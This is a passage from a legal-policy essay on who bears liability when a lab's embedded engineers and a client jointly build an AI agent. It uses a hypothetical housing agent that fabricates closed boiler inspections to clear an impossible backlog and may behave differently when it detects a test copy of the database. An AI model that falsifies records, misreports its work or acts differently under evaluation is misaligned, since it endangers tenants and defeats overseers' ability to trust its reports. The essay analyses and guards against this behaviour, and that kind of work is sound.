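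*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the whole supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks secret for commercial reasons, or may not realise they have created a risk. Other risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact. Under the paper's proposal, the company that uses the agent would remain primarily responsible, but what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented would also count. Microsoft funded the work, but the proposal would give companies like Microsoft more responsibility, so the funding is not a strong reason to distrust it.

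These objections are weaker for a co-built agent. Reed and colleagues describe developers who don't know how customers will use a model, and users who don't know its weaknesses. Lab engineers who work in the client's office can learn both. The written agreements that Article 25(4) requires should also help, although Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure duties can fix divided responsibility.

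Overlapping roles are easier to handle under the Product Liability Directive, because several companies can count as makers and the tenant can claim full compensation from any of them. But the companies must then argue about their shares of the liability under national law, with little guidance from the directive.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) approves of tracing responsibility along the supply chain but thinks European rules stop too soon. Singhal would also trace it to the people who produced a model's training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles, because the model's judgment comes partly from them. This reasonably explains where a model's behaviour comes from, but it is less useful for deciding who should pay the tenant. The people who ranked answers had no say in how the housing company would use the model. The lab chose the data, wrote the ranking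 instructions and sold the result, and the tenant can already sue it.

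## The case that embedded engineers owe a professional's care

A client that hires a lab's engineers is mostly paying for expert work. In the boiler case, the housing company spent twice as much on engineering as on the model. On this view, it hardly matters whether the finished agent is a product. The lab sold its engineers' skill, so it should be responsible if they did the job badly, as a firm of architects would be.

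Part of that skill is finding out how the client really works. Ethan Barnes, head of engineering at the automation company Eranova, said in TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* that these engineers uncover undocumented processes and manual workarounds. If an engineer learns that the housing company's clerks always phoned tenants after a visit but builds an agent that doesn't, the engineer may have done the job badly.

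Treating the engineers as professionals might also help the housing company recover its own $12 million loss, which falls under contract law rather than product liability. Some courts that reject product claims for purely financial loss allow negligence claims against professionals for the same loss.

### Reasonable care and promised results

Hatem and Howard explain in *Standard of Care and the Structural Engineer* (2009) that professionals normally have to use the skill and knowledge usual in their field. To prove that an engineer fell short, the client has to show that a competent engineer with the same information at the time would have acted differently. A bad result is not sufficient proof.

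A promise of results is stricter than a duty of care. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed foundations for offshore wind turbines using an international standard that contained a mathematical error, and the foundations failed. The trial judge found that the contractor had not been careless, but its contract also promised a design life of twenty years, so it had to bear repair costs of about €26 million.

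A lab cannot sensibly promise that an agent will never invent a record, but it can promise competent work, as OpenAI did in its agreement with California State University. If the contract omits that promise, the law may imply it. Pillsbury's *The Measure of Malpractice*, a guide to claims against architects and engineers, lists a duty of care implied into every contract for professional services, alongside professional negligence and breach of express promises.

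English law readily applies the same duty to IT consultants. *Duty to Advise and Warn*, published by the Society for Computers and Law, describes a company that bought a system on a consultant's recommendation, found both the hardware and the software inadequate, and eventually scrapped everything. The consultant accepted that it owed a duty of reasonable skill and care, so the parties argued about whether it had met that duty.

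### Why American courts doubt computer malpractice

American courts have been much more reluctant. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a new tort of computer malpractice. It reasoned that an activity should not carry greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business. Many courts have followed it.

Primerus' *IT/Computer Malpractice* gives the usual explanation, that the IT industry lacks established standards and regulation. An architect needs a licence and can lose it, but anyone can write prompts for an agent, and no licensing board will bar them from the work if the agent's output is deceptive.

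Whether embedded engineers count as professionals matters because of the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial loss. Several states let a client recover such losses from a negligent professional, according to Primerus. A client whose supplier isn't a professional may be able to sue only under its contract, subject to that contract's limits. Recovering financial losses for negligence is difficult under California law, which governs most of both labs' standard agreements. The California Supreme Court held in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) that the rule bars these claims unless they are independent of the parties' contract.

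The Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Graphics, Ltd. v. Ray J. Groves* (1989) is the best-known decision on the other side. Diversified Graphics, a screen printer that knew little about computers, hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it obtain a data-processing system. It wanted a "turnkey" system that its existing staff could operate without much training, but the one it got was hard to use and did not meet its needs. Ernst & Whinney replied that it had only assessed those needs and recommended a vendor, and it blamed the client's managers for the rest. A lab that helped a client build an agent could make much the same defense.

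The jury rejected the printer's claim for breach of contract, so the printer needed a claim outside the contract to recover anything. The jury set the damages for negligence at $150,000 and found the firm 55% at fault. The appeals court upheld the resulting award of $82,500, holding the firm to a professional standard because the printer had hired it for its superior knowledge of computer systems. The same split in the boiler case would make the lab liable for $6.6 million of the company's $12 million, before any cap.

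To determine the standard, the court looked partly at Ernst & Whinney's own practice guidelines, which incorporated rules from the accountants' professional body. Those rules required a consultant to tell the client about any reservations before accepting the job, plan and supervise the work, and report all significant results. Other evidence showed that a turnkey project required a trial period in which the new system ran in parallel with the old one.

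Agent builders have no professional body whose rules a court could borrow to set the standard of care. A client's lawyers could instead use the lab's own deployment guides, test plans and safety policies. *Diversified Graphics* is a good precedent for a client that relied on the lab's expertise, but a weaker one for a bank with its own AI team.

Clients may not want the professional standard. Ernst & Whinney had asked for the ordinary standard of care, and the court answered that a breach of the professional one is "more exacting and difficult to prove". Courts usually judge professionals by what their competent peers do, whereas in ordinary negligence an industry's customs are only evidence of what care is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court faulted the owner of two tugs for not having working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although hardly any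 tug companies supplied radios. If most agent builders don't yet test for faked records, the professional standard might excuse a lab for skipping those tests when the ordinary standard would not.

### What a competent agent builder might do

A client's expert witness would have to say what the lab's engineers should have done. That standard isn't settled for agents, but older IT cases and the labs' own rules suggest several parts of it.

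The engineers should test whether the agent cheats. In the boiler case, they could copy the maintenance database, fill it with overdue inspections, mark every inspector as unavailable and tell the agent to clear the backlog. An honest agent would report that it can't clear it. The engineers would then compare the entries the agent made with the log of what it did, ask it to explain any differences, and repeat the test with tighter deadlines and different wording. They could also run the agent alongside the clerks for a month, as the witnesses in *Diversified Graphics* would have expected, and call some of the tenants whose inspections it had closed.

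These tests can miss problems, because an agent might behave well in the copied database and badly in the real one, particularly if it can tell the two apart. Engineers who ran reasonable tests and found nothing would have a good defence. That is fair to them, but it would leave the housing company with its $12 million loss.

The agent should also have as little access as its job allows. OpenAI requires the subcontractors who work for its clients to follow "least privilege", which means giving each account only the access it needs, and to separate duties, so that no account can both carry out and approve the same sensitive step. These rules cover the subcontractors' own systems and accounts, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that competent engineers don't consider the same principles when setting an agent's permissions. With duties separated, the boiler agent would book the visit,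 and only the inspector's account could record that it took place.

Competent engineers would put specific warnings in writing. For example, they might tell the client that the agent can close an inspection without a certificate, that it did so in three of two hundred test runs, and that they advise against launching it until they have removed that permission.

If the client launches anyway, somebody should record who accepted the risk, what they knew and when they will review it. OpenAI already makes its subcontractors document their decisions about security risks. A signed record would protect the lab if the housing company had ignored good advice, and the company if the lab later falsely claimed to have given advice.

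Labs might get clients to sign long warnings that the clients don't understand. A warning also isn't a substitute for competent design. If engineers know about the problem and requiring a certificate would take an afternoon's work, they should probably do it.

The engineers' care would be judged by the standard practice at the time of the work. A lab that helped build an agent in 2026 shouldn't be liable in 2028 for failing to run a test that nobody had invented in 2026, although it might be if its engineers were still maintaining the agent.

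### BSkyB, EDS and the nine-month promise

Engineers make some of their most important statements while a client is deciding whether to hire them. The British broadcaster BSkyB recovered far more for a false statement of this kind than its contract allowed for bad work.

In 2000, Sky chose the IT supplier EDS to build a system for managing its customer relationships. The system was due to launch on July 31, 2001 and to be complete by March 1, 2002, on a budget of £47.6 million, according to SCL's *BSkyB v EDS* (2010). Relations broke down in 2002 and Sky built the system itself. By Sky's account, the work took until March 2006 and cost about £265 million.

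The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, except for fraud. Sky accused EDS of five fraudulent misrepresentations, and the judge upheld only the one about time. EDS had told Sky that it had properly analysed how long the project would take and had reasonable grounds to believe it could meet the schedule. But nobody had worked out what had to happen before launch, put the tasks in a credible order or calculated how many people the work would need. Joe Galloway, the managing director behind the bid, had offered the date Sky wanted, and he later lied under oath in court.

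The Technology and Construction Court's *BSkyB Limited v HP Enterprise Services UK Limited* (2010) records that EDS had to accept damages of at least £270 million because the liability cap didn't cover fraud. Out-Law (2010) reported that the companies settled for £318 million, more than ten times the cap. Sky put its legal costs at £49 million, and the court awarded it 85% of the amount to be allowed in a later assessment. Few clients of an AI lab could afford the litigation needed to establish whether their own case is as strong.

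Sky's claim about the quality of the work was worth much less because the £30 million cap applied to it. The judge found that EDS had failed to use reasonable skill and care, because it had no effective programme management, documented its design poorly and assigned too few technical and managerial staff. A professional's duty of care is meant to cover failings like these, but the judge also said that a claimant shouldn't be able to use a duty of care in tort to escape a limit in the contract. Under English law, then, the housing company would gain little by calling the lab's engineers negligent if it had agreed to cap the lab's liability for negligence.

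The case doesn't require suppliers to predict everything correctly. Sky failed to show that EDS had estimated the cost dishonestly or by an improper process, although by Sky's account the system cost more than five times the budget. The judge accepted that estimates for large IT projects become more reliable as the work goes on. A lab's engineer can therefore say, "We think this will work, but we haven't tested it on your data," and turn out to be wrong. Saying "We've tested it for false records" when nobody has would be much more dangerous.

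The "entire agreement" clause, meant to stop Sky from relying on statements outside the contract, did not protect EDS either. A client may be able to sue over a lie in a salesperson's email even if the email is not a term of the contract. California's Civil Code similarly prevents a company from using a contract to exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud.

### CIS, IBM and the money already spent

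The outcome of *CIS General Insurance v. IBM* depended on what the parties had left out of an exclusion clause, and did not require fraud. CIS agreed to pay IBM £50.2 million to build a new IT system and £125.6 million to manage it for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Effectively excluding claims for wasted expenditure*. IBM fell behind, and Hill Dickinson's *IT Contracts* gives projected delays of 18 months for the first release and 31 months for the second.

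In March 2017, IBM invoiced CIS for software licences. CIS disputed the invoice because of the delays, and IBM terminated the contract for non-payment. The trial judge held in 2021 that IBM had no right to terminate. CIS had paid IBM £34.1 million and other suppliers large sums, but never received the system.

CIS asked for the money it had wasted. The trial judge valued this claim at £122 million but awarded none of it. The contract excluded "loss of profit, revenue, savings", and the judge reasoned that wasted spending was only another way to measure the profits and savings the system would have produced. CIS was left with about £13 million for other breaches.

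The Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2022, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Exclusion of claims for wasted expenditure* (2022) explains why. The clause didn't mention wasted expenditure, and a party needs clear words to give up such a valuable claim. Lost profits depend on guesses about what would have happened, while invoices and receipts show what a client has spent. CIS had also lost the system itself, not just any savings it might have brought. IBM had to pay more than £80 million, and a separate cap kept the award from reaching £122 million.

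IBM and CIS decided who would bear the cost of failure when they signed their contract, though both presumably expected the project to succeed. Before signing, a client hiring a lab should likewise ask what it can recover if it has to abandon the agent, and name fees, staff time and payments to other suppliers in the contract. In the boiler case, the obvious item is the $4 million for engineering. The company could claim either its wasted spending or the profits it had expected, but not both. The lab would argue that some of the money wasn't wasted, because the agent booked many real inspections before anyone noticed the false ones.

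### An engineer who takes orders from the client

Employers are normally liable for what their employees do carelessly at work, a rule called vicarious liability. The rule doesn't treat the agent as an employee, so the tenant first has to show that a person was careless, such as the engineer who let the agent close inspections without a certificate.

Suppose that engineer is on the lab's payroll but takes daily instructions from the housing company's operations manager. The lab could argue under the borrowed-servant rule that it had lent the engineer to the company, which had temporarily become the employer. This argument rarely works for skilled staff.

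In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), a harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships, and the driver injured a worker. The House of Lords held that the board was still liable because the stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to operate the crane. An employer that wants to pass responsibility to a borrower has the heavy burden of showing that the borrower could control how the employee did the careless act. The hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' employee, but Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* points out that the terms between two companies cannot affect what they owe the injured person.

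The operations manager is in much the same position as the stevedores. The manager can tell the engineer to automate boiler inspections before lift repairs, but probably can't tell the engineer how to write a permission check. The lab would have a better argument if the client's technical staff had dictated the permissions and the engineer had merely typed them in.

A business that borrows a worker does sometimes become responsible for the worker's wrongs. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), the Court of Appeal held a nightclub liable for an assault by a doorman whom a security company had supplied. Law Gazette's *Bounced into liability* lists the questions that matter in such cases, including who pays the employee, who can dismiss them and who should have prevented the careless act.

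English courts had assumed since 1826 that only one employer could be vicariously liable for the same act. The Court of Appeal dropped this assumption in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005). A labour supplier had sent a fitter and his mate to work for a subcontractor that was installing air conditioning in a factory. The mate took a short cut through ducting, set off the sprinklers and flooded the factory. The supplier's fitter and the subcontractor's supervisor could both have told him not to, and the court held the two companies equally responsible.

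The two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who was entitled to control the careless act, while Lord Justice Rix asked whether the employee was so much a part of both businesses that both should be liable. The UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's test in 2012, in a case about abuse at a school whose teachers belonged to a religious order. It also observed that many employees have skills nobody else in their company could direct, so control over how they work is no longer a realistic test of employment.

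Rix's test could easily cover a forward-deployed engineer who spends a year in the client's office. Pinsent Masons' *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* warned that the ruling might affect mixed teams of in-house and outsourced IT staff, where one person takes instructions from two companies. Under a similar California rule in *Marsh v. Tilley Steel* (1980), two employers who share control of a worker can both be liable for the worker's carelessness.

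If a court applied the *Viasystems* split to the boiler case, the lab and the housing company would each bear $1.5 million of the tenant's $3 million, unless an indemnity shifted the loss. But May thought that courts would rarely need to hold two employers vicariously liable if one of them was itself at fault. The housing company was probably at fault, because it never checked whether the inspections had happened. A court might therefore divide the loss according to each company's own failings, and spend little time on which company was responsible for the engineer.

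### A separate company and its parent

These rules are harder to apply when the lab provides engineers through a separate company, as with Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company. A parent company isn't normally liable for a subsidiary's mistakes just because it owns or controls the subsidiary. Sky's claims against EDS's American parent failed, although its claims against the British subsidiary succeeded.

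If the housing company hired the Deployment Company, it would usually have to sue the Deployment Company over bad engineering. This may not matter much in practice, since the Deployment Company is funded well enough to pay damages. It would matter a lot if the engineering firm were small and its insurance didn't cover losses from agents that invent records.

A parent company can still be liable for what it does itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant, the US Supreme Court distinguished between owning a subsidiary and running its facility. A parent could be directly liable if someone with "no hat to wear but the parent's hat" managed the facility. The ruling interpreted an environmental statute, but the distinction is useful here. An OpenAI engineer on loan to the Deployment Company still works for OpenAI, so under the borrowed-servant rule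 OpenAI would probably remain liable for that engineer's carelessness, and the Deployment Company might be liable too.

English law can also impose a duty directly on the parent. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued the British parent of a mining company over polluted water. The court let the case continue and said that a parent may owe a duty if it takes over or shares the management of the activity, or if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiary and doesn't. OpenAI's description of the Deployment Company as an extension of itself wouldn't be enough alone, but it would help a client who could also show that OpenAI's staff approved the agent's design or tests.

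The same argument is harder to make against Anthropic, which has not said that it controls Ode. A client would need evidence of what Anthropic's people did on the project. The client should find out at the start who employs each engineer, because the companies will have reasons to disagree about that later.

### Subcontractors, and who tells the client

A lab may also hire an independent firm to do some of the work. Companies are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, a rule the UK Supreme Court confirmed in a 2020 case about a doctor who examined job applicants for Barclays Bank. The tenant may therefore have to sue the subcontractor. The client is in a better position if the lab promised to provide the engineering, because hiring another firm to do it doesn't cancel the promise.

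OpenAI's security rules for these subcontractors give it detailed information about who did what. The subcontractor must list everyone who will work on a project at least 15 days before it starts. It must also give OpenAI the relevant logs on request, but the rules don't give the client the same right. The logs can still have gaps, because the rules let the subcontractor trace a privileged action to an approved service account instead of a named person. If several engineers deploy changes through one account, the log may show that the account removed the certificate requirement but not who decided to remove it.

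The subcontractor must tell OpenAI about a security incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It may not tell the client, a regulator or anyone else unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it, and OpenAI generally controls the timing and content of any notice.

The restriction has ordinary reasons. Early reports of a security breach are often wrong, and a client could get conflicting accounts from two companies. The subcontractor's report also has to include what OpenAI needs to meet its own obligations to notify customers. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with a professional's duty to report significant problems to the client. An engineer in the housing company's office might know that something had altered the company's records and have to wait for OpenAI's permission to mention it.

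The rules don't mention alignment failures. They define a security incident as actual or reasonably suspected unauthorised access to, or alteration, loss or compromise of, data or systems. If the boiler agent got around its permissions to change a record, that would probably qualify. If the engineers had given it permission to close inspections and it closed them falsely, the alteration would arguably be authorised, and the subcontractor might have no duty under these rules to report it to anyone. The rules on incidents wouldn't stop the subcontractor from telling the client, but its confidentiality obligations might.

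The housing company could deal with this in its contract with the lab. The contract could count a false or concealed record as an incident even if the agent had permission to write it. It could also require the lab to report the incident to the company within a day of learning about it, including when a subcontractor finds it first.

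## The case for dividing responsibility by layer and by stage

A duty of care stays vague until something goes wrong and a court decides what a competent engineer would have done. Cloud computing companies and their customers, by contrast, divide the security work before the customer runs anything, so each side can look up its tasks. Several technology companies and industry groups have adapted this practice for AI. It could work for agents that a lab and its client build together if they also agree on when each task passes from one to the other.

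### How the cloud divides security

A cloud customer rents computers, storage or software that the supplier runs. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Amazon protects the buildings, machines, networks and software behind its services. The customer protects what it puts in the cloud and decides who can use it.

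The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual server from Amazon has to update the operating system, manage the applications it installs and configure the firewall. If the customer only rents storage, Amazon also runs the operating system, and the customer mainly has to classify its data, choose whether to encrypt it and set permissions. Google Cloud describes the same pattern, with the customer doing most of the security work on rented infrastructure and the least on finished software. The customer is always responsible for its data and access policies.

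Some tasks fall to both Amazon and its customer. Amazon patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own operating system, and each trains its own staff. AWS calls these shared controls, but each company does its part separately, which is much easier than jointly writing one set of instructions for an agent.

### The layers of an AI system

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to data, plugins and other software, so most of an agent's harness belongs there. The usage layer covers how people use the application, including their training and access rights.

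How much responsibility Microsoft assigns a customer depends on what the customer buys. With a finished product such as Copilot, the customer manages how its staff use the service and secures its data. A customer that builds an application on Microsoft's AI platform must also secure the application, and one that brings its own model must secure the model too. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products because these leave them with the least to do.

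Microsoft also has a more general rule that security responsibilities "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". For a co-built agent, this rule could divide responsibility very differently from the layers. Under the layers, the customer is responsible for a custom application, but if a lab's engineer writes the permission check, the lab performed that task and would generally be responsible for it under the rule.

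The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has a more detailed scheme called the AI Controls Matrix. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) introduced the latest version in July. The matrix is a long list of controls, or safeguards such as access rules, with the parties that should own each one. Virtualization Review (2026) lists five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestration service provider, application provider and AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance defines the orchestration role as supplying the platforms that integrate and govern models inside a business, which is close to what an integrator does. Tripwire explains that the matrix also ties controls to phases of a system's life.

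In the boiler case, the lab is the model provider and the housing company is the AI customer. The lab's engineers and the company's staff jointly fill the orchestration and application roles, which cover the certificate requirement.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is stricter about overlaps. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to found, and has five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its main principle is that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

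The framework illustrates this with a chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for how easily the model can be tricked and for documenting that weakness. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers from each other so that the damage cannot spread. The application developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the company using it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could see. CoSAI wants people to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" instead of asking whose fault the incident was.

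Google, by contrast, criticises shared responsibility as a basis for cloud security. Google Cloud argues that customers must understand every service and setting to do their part, and that many can't keep up. It also admits that responsibility for managing incidents is hard to define, since customers often need the supplier's help to investigate. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud says the boundaries are too rigid and can leave gaps.

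Google calls its alternative "shared fate". It gives customers ready-made configurations with its recommended security settings already switched on, and stays involved as they run their systems. It also offers to pass data about a customer's security to the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, which can use it to quote for a policy. Google shares less of the risk than the name suggests, because the insurers take it on and Google doesn't offer to pay for a customer's loss. But the emphasis on safe defaults is sensible. A lab that followed it would give its engineers a standard harness in which no agent can close a safety record without evidence, and would make the engineers justify any exception.

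### Why each party should answer for what it controls

The best argument for dividing responsibility by layer is that people can only fix what they can see and change. The housing company can't retrain the model, and the lab can't phone tenants every week after its engineers have left. If the lab had to guarantee everything the agent did, it would depend on client staff it doesn't manage, while a company made to guarantee the model's behaviour would be answering for training it knows nothing about.

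Dividing tasks is also useful before anyone is hurt. If the parties write down that someone must test the agent for false records, and then find that nobody has the job, they can assign it that day. Under product liability and negligence law, they would discover the same gap years later, through litigation.

The list can also be specific about the agent. If each task is written down with a name beside it, the operations manager knows whether to check the inspectors' certificates or assume that the engineers have automated the check, which a general promise of reasonable care would leave unclear.

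### Capital One and the firewall

Cloud customers have relied on these divisions for years, and two large breaches show how they work under pressure.

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied data on about 106 million people from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall. Thompson used it to reach an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials to programs running on a server, and those credentials gave access to much more of the bank's storage than the firewall needed.

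Amazon's model makes the customer responsible for the firewall's configuration and the permissions, which Amazon blamed when it answered questions from Senator Ron Wyden. In October 2019, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that Google and Microsoft had already protected their customers against this kind of trick.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle its customers' lawsuits.

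Those customers had sued Amazon too. In September 2020, a federal court in Virginia let negligence claims against both companies go ahead, even though under Amazon's own model the bank was responsible for the faulty settings. The settlement also ended the case against Amazon, so no jury decided whether Amazon had been negligent.

In November 2019 Amazon released a version of the credential service that is much harder to trick, but customers had to choose to require it. Amazon made the safer version the default only for server types released from mid-2024, about five years after the breach.

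### Snowflake and the missing second password

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with real usernames and passwords that malware had stolen from people's computers, in some cases years earlier. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

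The accounts the criminals entered did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered it and customers were responsible for using it, but until July 2024 their administrators had no simple way to make it compulsory for all staff.

AT&T lost records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers and agreed to pay $28 million to settle claims over the breach. Snowflake was also sued, despite its position on the chart. In October 2024, a panel of federal judges sent lawsuits against Snowflake and several of its customers to a single court in Montana. The same month, Snowflake began requiring multi-factor authentication by default for people who sign in with a password on new accounts.

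In both breaches, the supplier could plausibly say that the customer had missed a task. But the supplier could also make that mistake much rarer for every customer at once, and eventually did. This is a good reason to take Google's point about defaults seriously. It also suggests checking whether each party on a chart has the means to do the tasks assigned to it.

Outsiders attacked Capital One and Snowflake's customers. The boiler agent instead used access that someone had deliberately given it, so a security team looking for intruders may find none.

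### Assigning a task does not assign the bill

Capital One's case also shows why a responsibility chart doesn't settle who is liable. A chart assigns jobs, but who pays depends on the contract, the law and sometimes a regulator's decision. The tenant never agreed to the housing company's chart, so the lab can't defeat the tenant's claim just by pointing out that the chart made the client responsible for permissions.

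The chart might still matter as evidence. If the lab was supposed to test for false records and didn't, the tenant's lawyers would use that to show carelessness. If the company was supposed to phone tenants and never did, the lab would use that against the company.

The parties can give the chart more force by making it part of the contract. A signed duty to test for false records would give the housing company the kind of promise that the standard terms lack. If the lab skipped the test and the company could prove that this caused its losses, the company could recover its direct losses up to the cap. The chart would not raise the cap, so a client that wants a higher one has to negotiate it separately.

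### When the lab's staff work on the client's side

Cloud responsibility charts are designed for suppliers that work only on their own layers. Amazon runs the servers, and the customer sets the permissions. But a lab's forward-deployed engineer works on the client's layers, often through the client's accounts, on a harness the client will keep. A chart based on layers would make the client responsible for nearly all of that work, while Microsoft's rule that responsibility depends on who performs the task would make the lab responsible for much of it.

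The second answer is better during the build, when the engineer knows why the agent can close an inspection and can change that in an hour. The answer gets worse as the client's staff edit the harness and the engineer moves on to another client. A responsibility chart for a co-built agent therefore needs to show who is responsible for each layer and between which dates.

Joint work also makes it difficult to find one accountable party. CoSAI's list of roles gives the supplier of an agent framework primary responsibility for safety controls on tools, and the application developer a supporting one. That works if the two are separate companies with separate code. In the boiler case, an engineer from the lab and a database administrator from the housing company may have set up the agent's access together. They could make one person accountable for that setting, but they would have to choose the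 person themselves, because the architecture doesn't determine who it is.

The harder problem is that an agent can misbehave even when every part of it looks sound. Suppose the lab trained the model to keep trying when a task is difficult, which customers want. The harness lets the agent close inspections, as the clerks always could, and the manager tells it to clear the backlog, which is an ordinary request. If no inspectors are available, a persistent agent can shorten the list by closing inspections that nobody has done. Each layer's owner can then truthfully say that their controls worked as designed.

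CoSAI partly deals with this through a governance role, usually within the organisation that uses the system, to check that safeguards work and that someone is accountable at every layer. But a housing company's compliance officer is unlikely to predict how a model will respond to an impossible target. The lab's engineers are much more likely to predict this while they are building the agent. The parties should therefore treat the whole agent's behaviour as a separate component, with its own tests and one named owner. The lab would be the first owner, and the client would take over only when it can run the tests.

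### A division for the boiler agent

The table divides five jobs across four stages. It is a proposal for this one agent, and a bank with its own AI team might sensibly take over some of the jobs sooner.

| Job | Build | Trial | Live, engineers on site | After handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | Client issues them, for a copied database only | Client lets the agent read live records but not close inspections | Client lends engineers access for each change | Client cancels the lab's accounts |
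| Logs | Lab keeps them, client gets a copy | Client keeps them, lab gets a copy | Client keeps them, lab gets a copy | Client keeps them |
| Evaluations | Lab writes them, using the client's cases | Lab runs them, client approves the launch | Lab runs them, client phones tenants | Client does both |
| Power to stop the agent | Either | Either | Either | Client, though the lab can cut off the model |
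| Retesting when the model changes or retires | Lab | Lab | Lab | Client, after notice from the lab |

More than one party can safely hold the power to stop the agent, because it still stops if they all use that power. Sharing the duty to retest the agent is riskier, because each party may assume that another has done it.

**Build.** The client should give each engineer a separate account with an end date, so that actions in the logs can be traced to a person. The client's clerks should supply cases for the evaluations, since they know how inspections go wrong, for example when a tenant won't open the door and the visit has to be rebooked. The lab should write the tests for cheating, and ideally someone at the lab who didn't build the agent should run them.

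**Trial.** The agent works on the live backlog but can only propose entries, and a clerk makes each one after seeing the certificate. If the agent proposes to close an inspection that never happened, the housing company finds out without endangering anyone. The company decides whether to launch, because its tenants bear the risk, but the lab has to show it every failed test first. During the trial, the company should start keeping the main logs somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

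**Live running.** The engineers are still around but no longer have permanent access to the live system. To change a prompt, an engineer asks for access, makes the change and reruns the tests. The company phones a sample of tenants. A manager must be able to stop the agent at any hour, and the clerks must know how to book inspections by hand while it is off, or the manager will hesitate to stop it. The lab should also have to stop the agent, or tell the manager to, as soon as lab staff see a false entry.

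**After handover.** The company cancels the lab's accounts on the day the engineers leave. Some of the stolen Snowflake passwords were several years old and still worked, and a thief could use an engineer's forgotten account in the same way. If the company wants the lab to keep an account for support, it should set an end date and record what the lab may do with the account. A lab that can still rewrite the harness has not really handed it over, and should remain responsible for testing its changes. European product law also gives weight to this kind of continuing control.

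The lab always keeps the power to stop serving the model, because the model runs on its computers or those of a cloud partner. Doing so halts all of the agent's work, including legitimate bookings. The lab usually can't reopen the false inspections or warn the tenants, so cutting off the model is a poor substitute for the client's own stop button.

### When the model changes

An agent can start to misbehave after handover, even if the client hasn't changed it, when the lab updates the underlying model. Labs generally let customers stay on a fixed version of a model so that an update doesn't unexpectedly affect a working agent. That only postpones the problem, because the labs eventually retire old versions. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

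Sixty days is plenty of time to rerun a good set of tests, but it is short for a company that has lost the tests, or never received them, and has to find someone who understands the harness. The evaluations, including the copied database, the scoring rules and the old model's results, are therefore among the most important things for the engineers to leave behind. Without the old results, the company can't tell whether three false records in two hundred runs is better or worse than before.

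The client should rerun the tests for cheating even if the new model is more accurate, since a more capable model may find a way around the certificate requirement that the old one missed. If the new model fails, the client needs another one to use. Mizan (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineering handover*, suggests that the contract name a fallback for every model. The client would have to test the fallback too, or it might switch to an untested model in a hurry.

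Only the lab knows what it changed in training, so along with the retirement date, it should include in its notice any known tendency of the replacement model to make false records or hide actions, and whether that tendency has become more common. The client can then focus its tests on the likely problems.

### Whether clients can take over

All of this assumes that the client can run the agent after the engineers leave. But *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe* (Gibson, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon agentic AI built by vendors' forward-deployed engineers because of high costs and because they can't develop it themselves.

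The 70% is a prediction, not a measured failure rate. Mizan, who runs a firm that supplies such engineers, found no explanation of the number in the press coverage. Gartner presumably means 70% of the enterprises that buy these agents, since most enterprises have never had one. The forecast is about cost and maintenance rather than deception, but it is still relevant because a company that can't change its agent can't repair one that fakes records. If nobody can check an agent, abandoning it would be the right decision.

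Mukul Saha, an analyst at Gartner, advises clients to settle ownership, knowledge transfer and the exit plan before they sign, and to pair the engineers with their own staff during the project. Saha also tells them to carry out the exit plan on time, even if their staff aren't ready. This is reasonable advice about fees, and CIO Dive mentions a similar worry, that a client may have to "pay a premium fee forever". But if an agent handles safety checks and nobody else can run the tests, sending the engineers home on schedule would be reckless. The client could switch the agent off until its staff are ready, which keeps the exit date and protects the tenants.

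Mizan proposes measuring readiness by the number of days from handover until one of the client's engineers changes the live system without contacting the vendor. This is a good measure of independence, but it is dangerous to use alone because a staff member who deleted the certificate requirement on the second day would score extremely well. The measure should count only changes that pass the full set of tests, and the client's engineer should run those tests.

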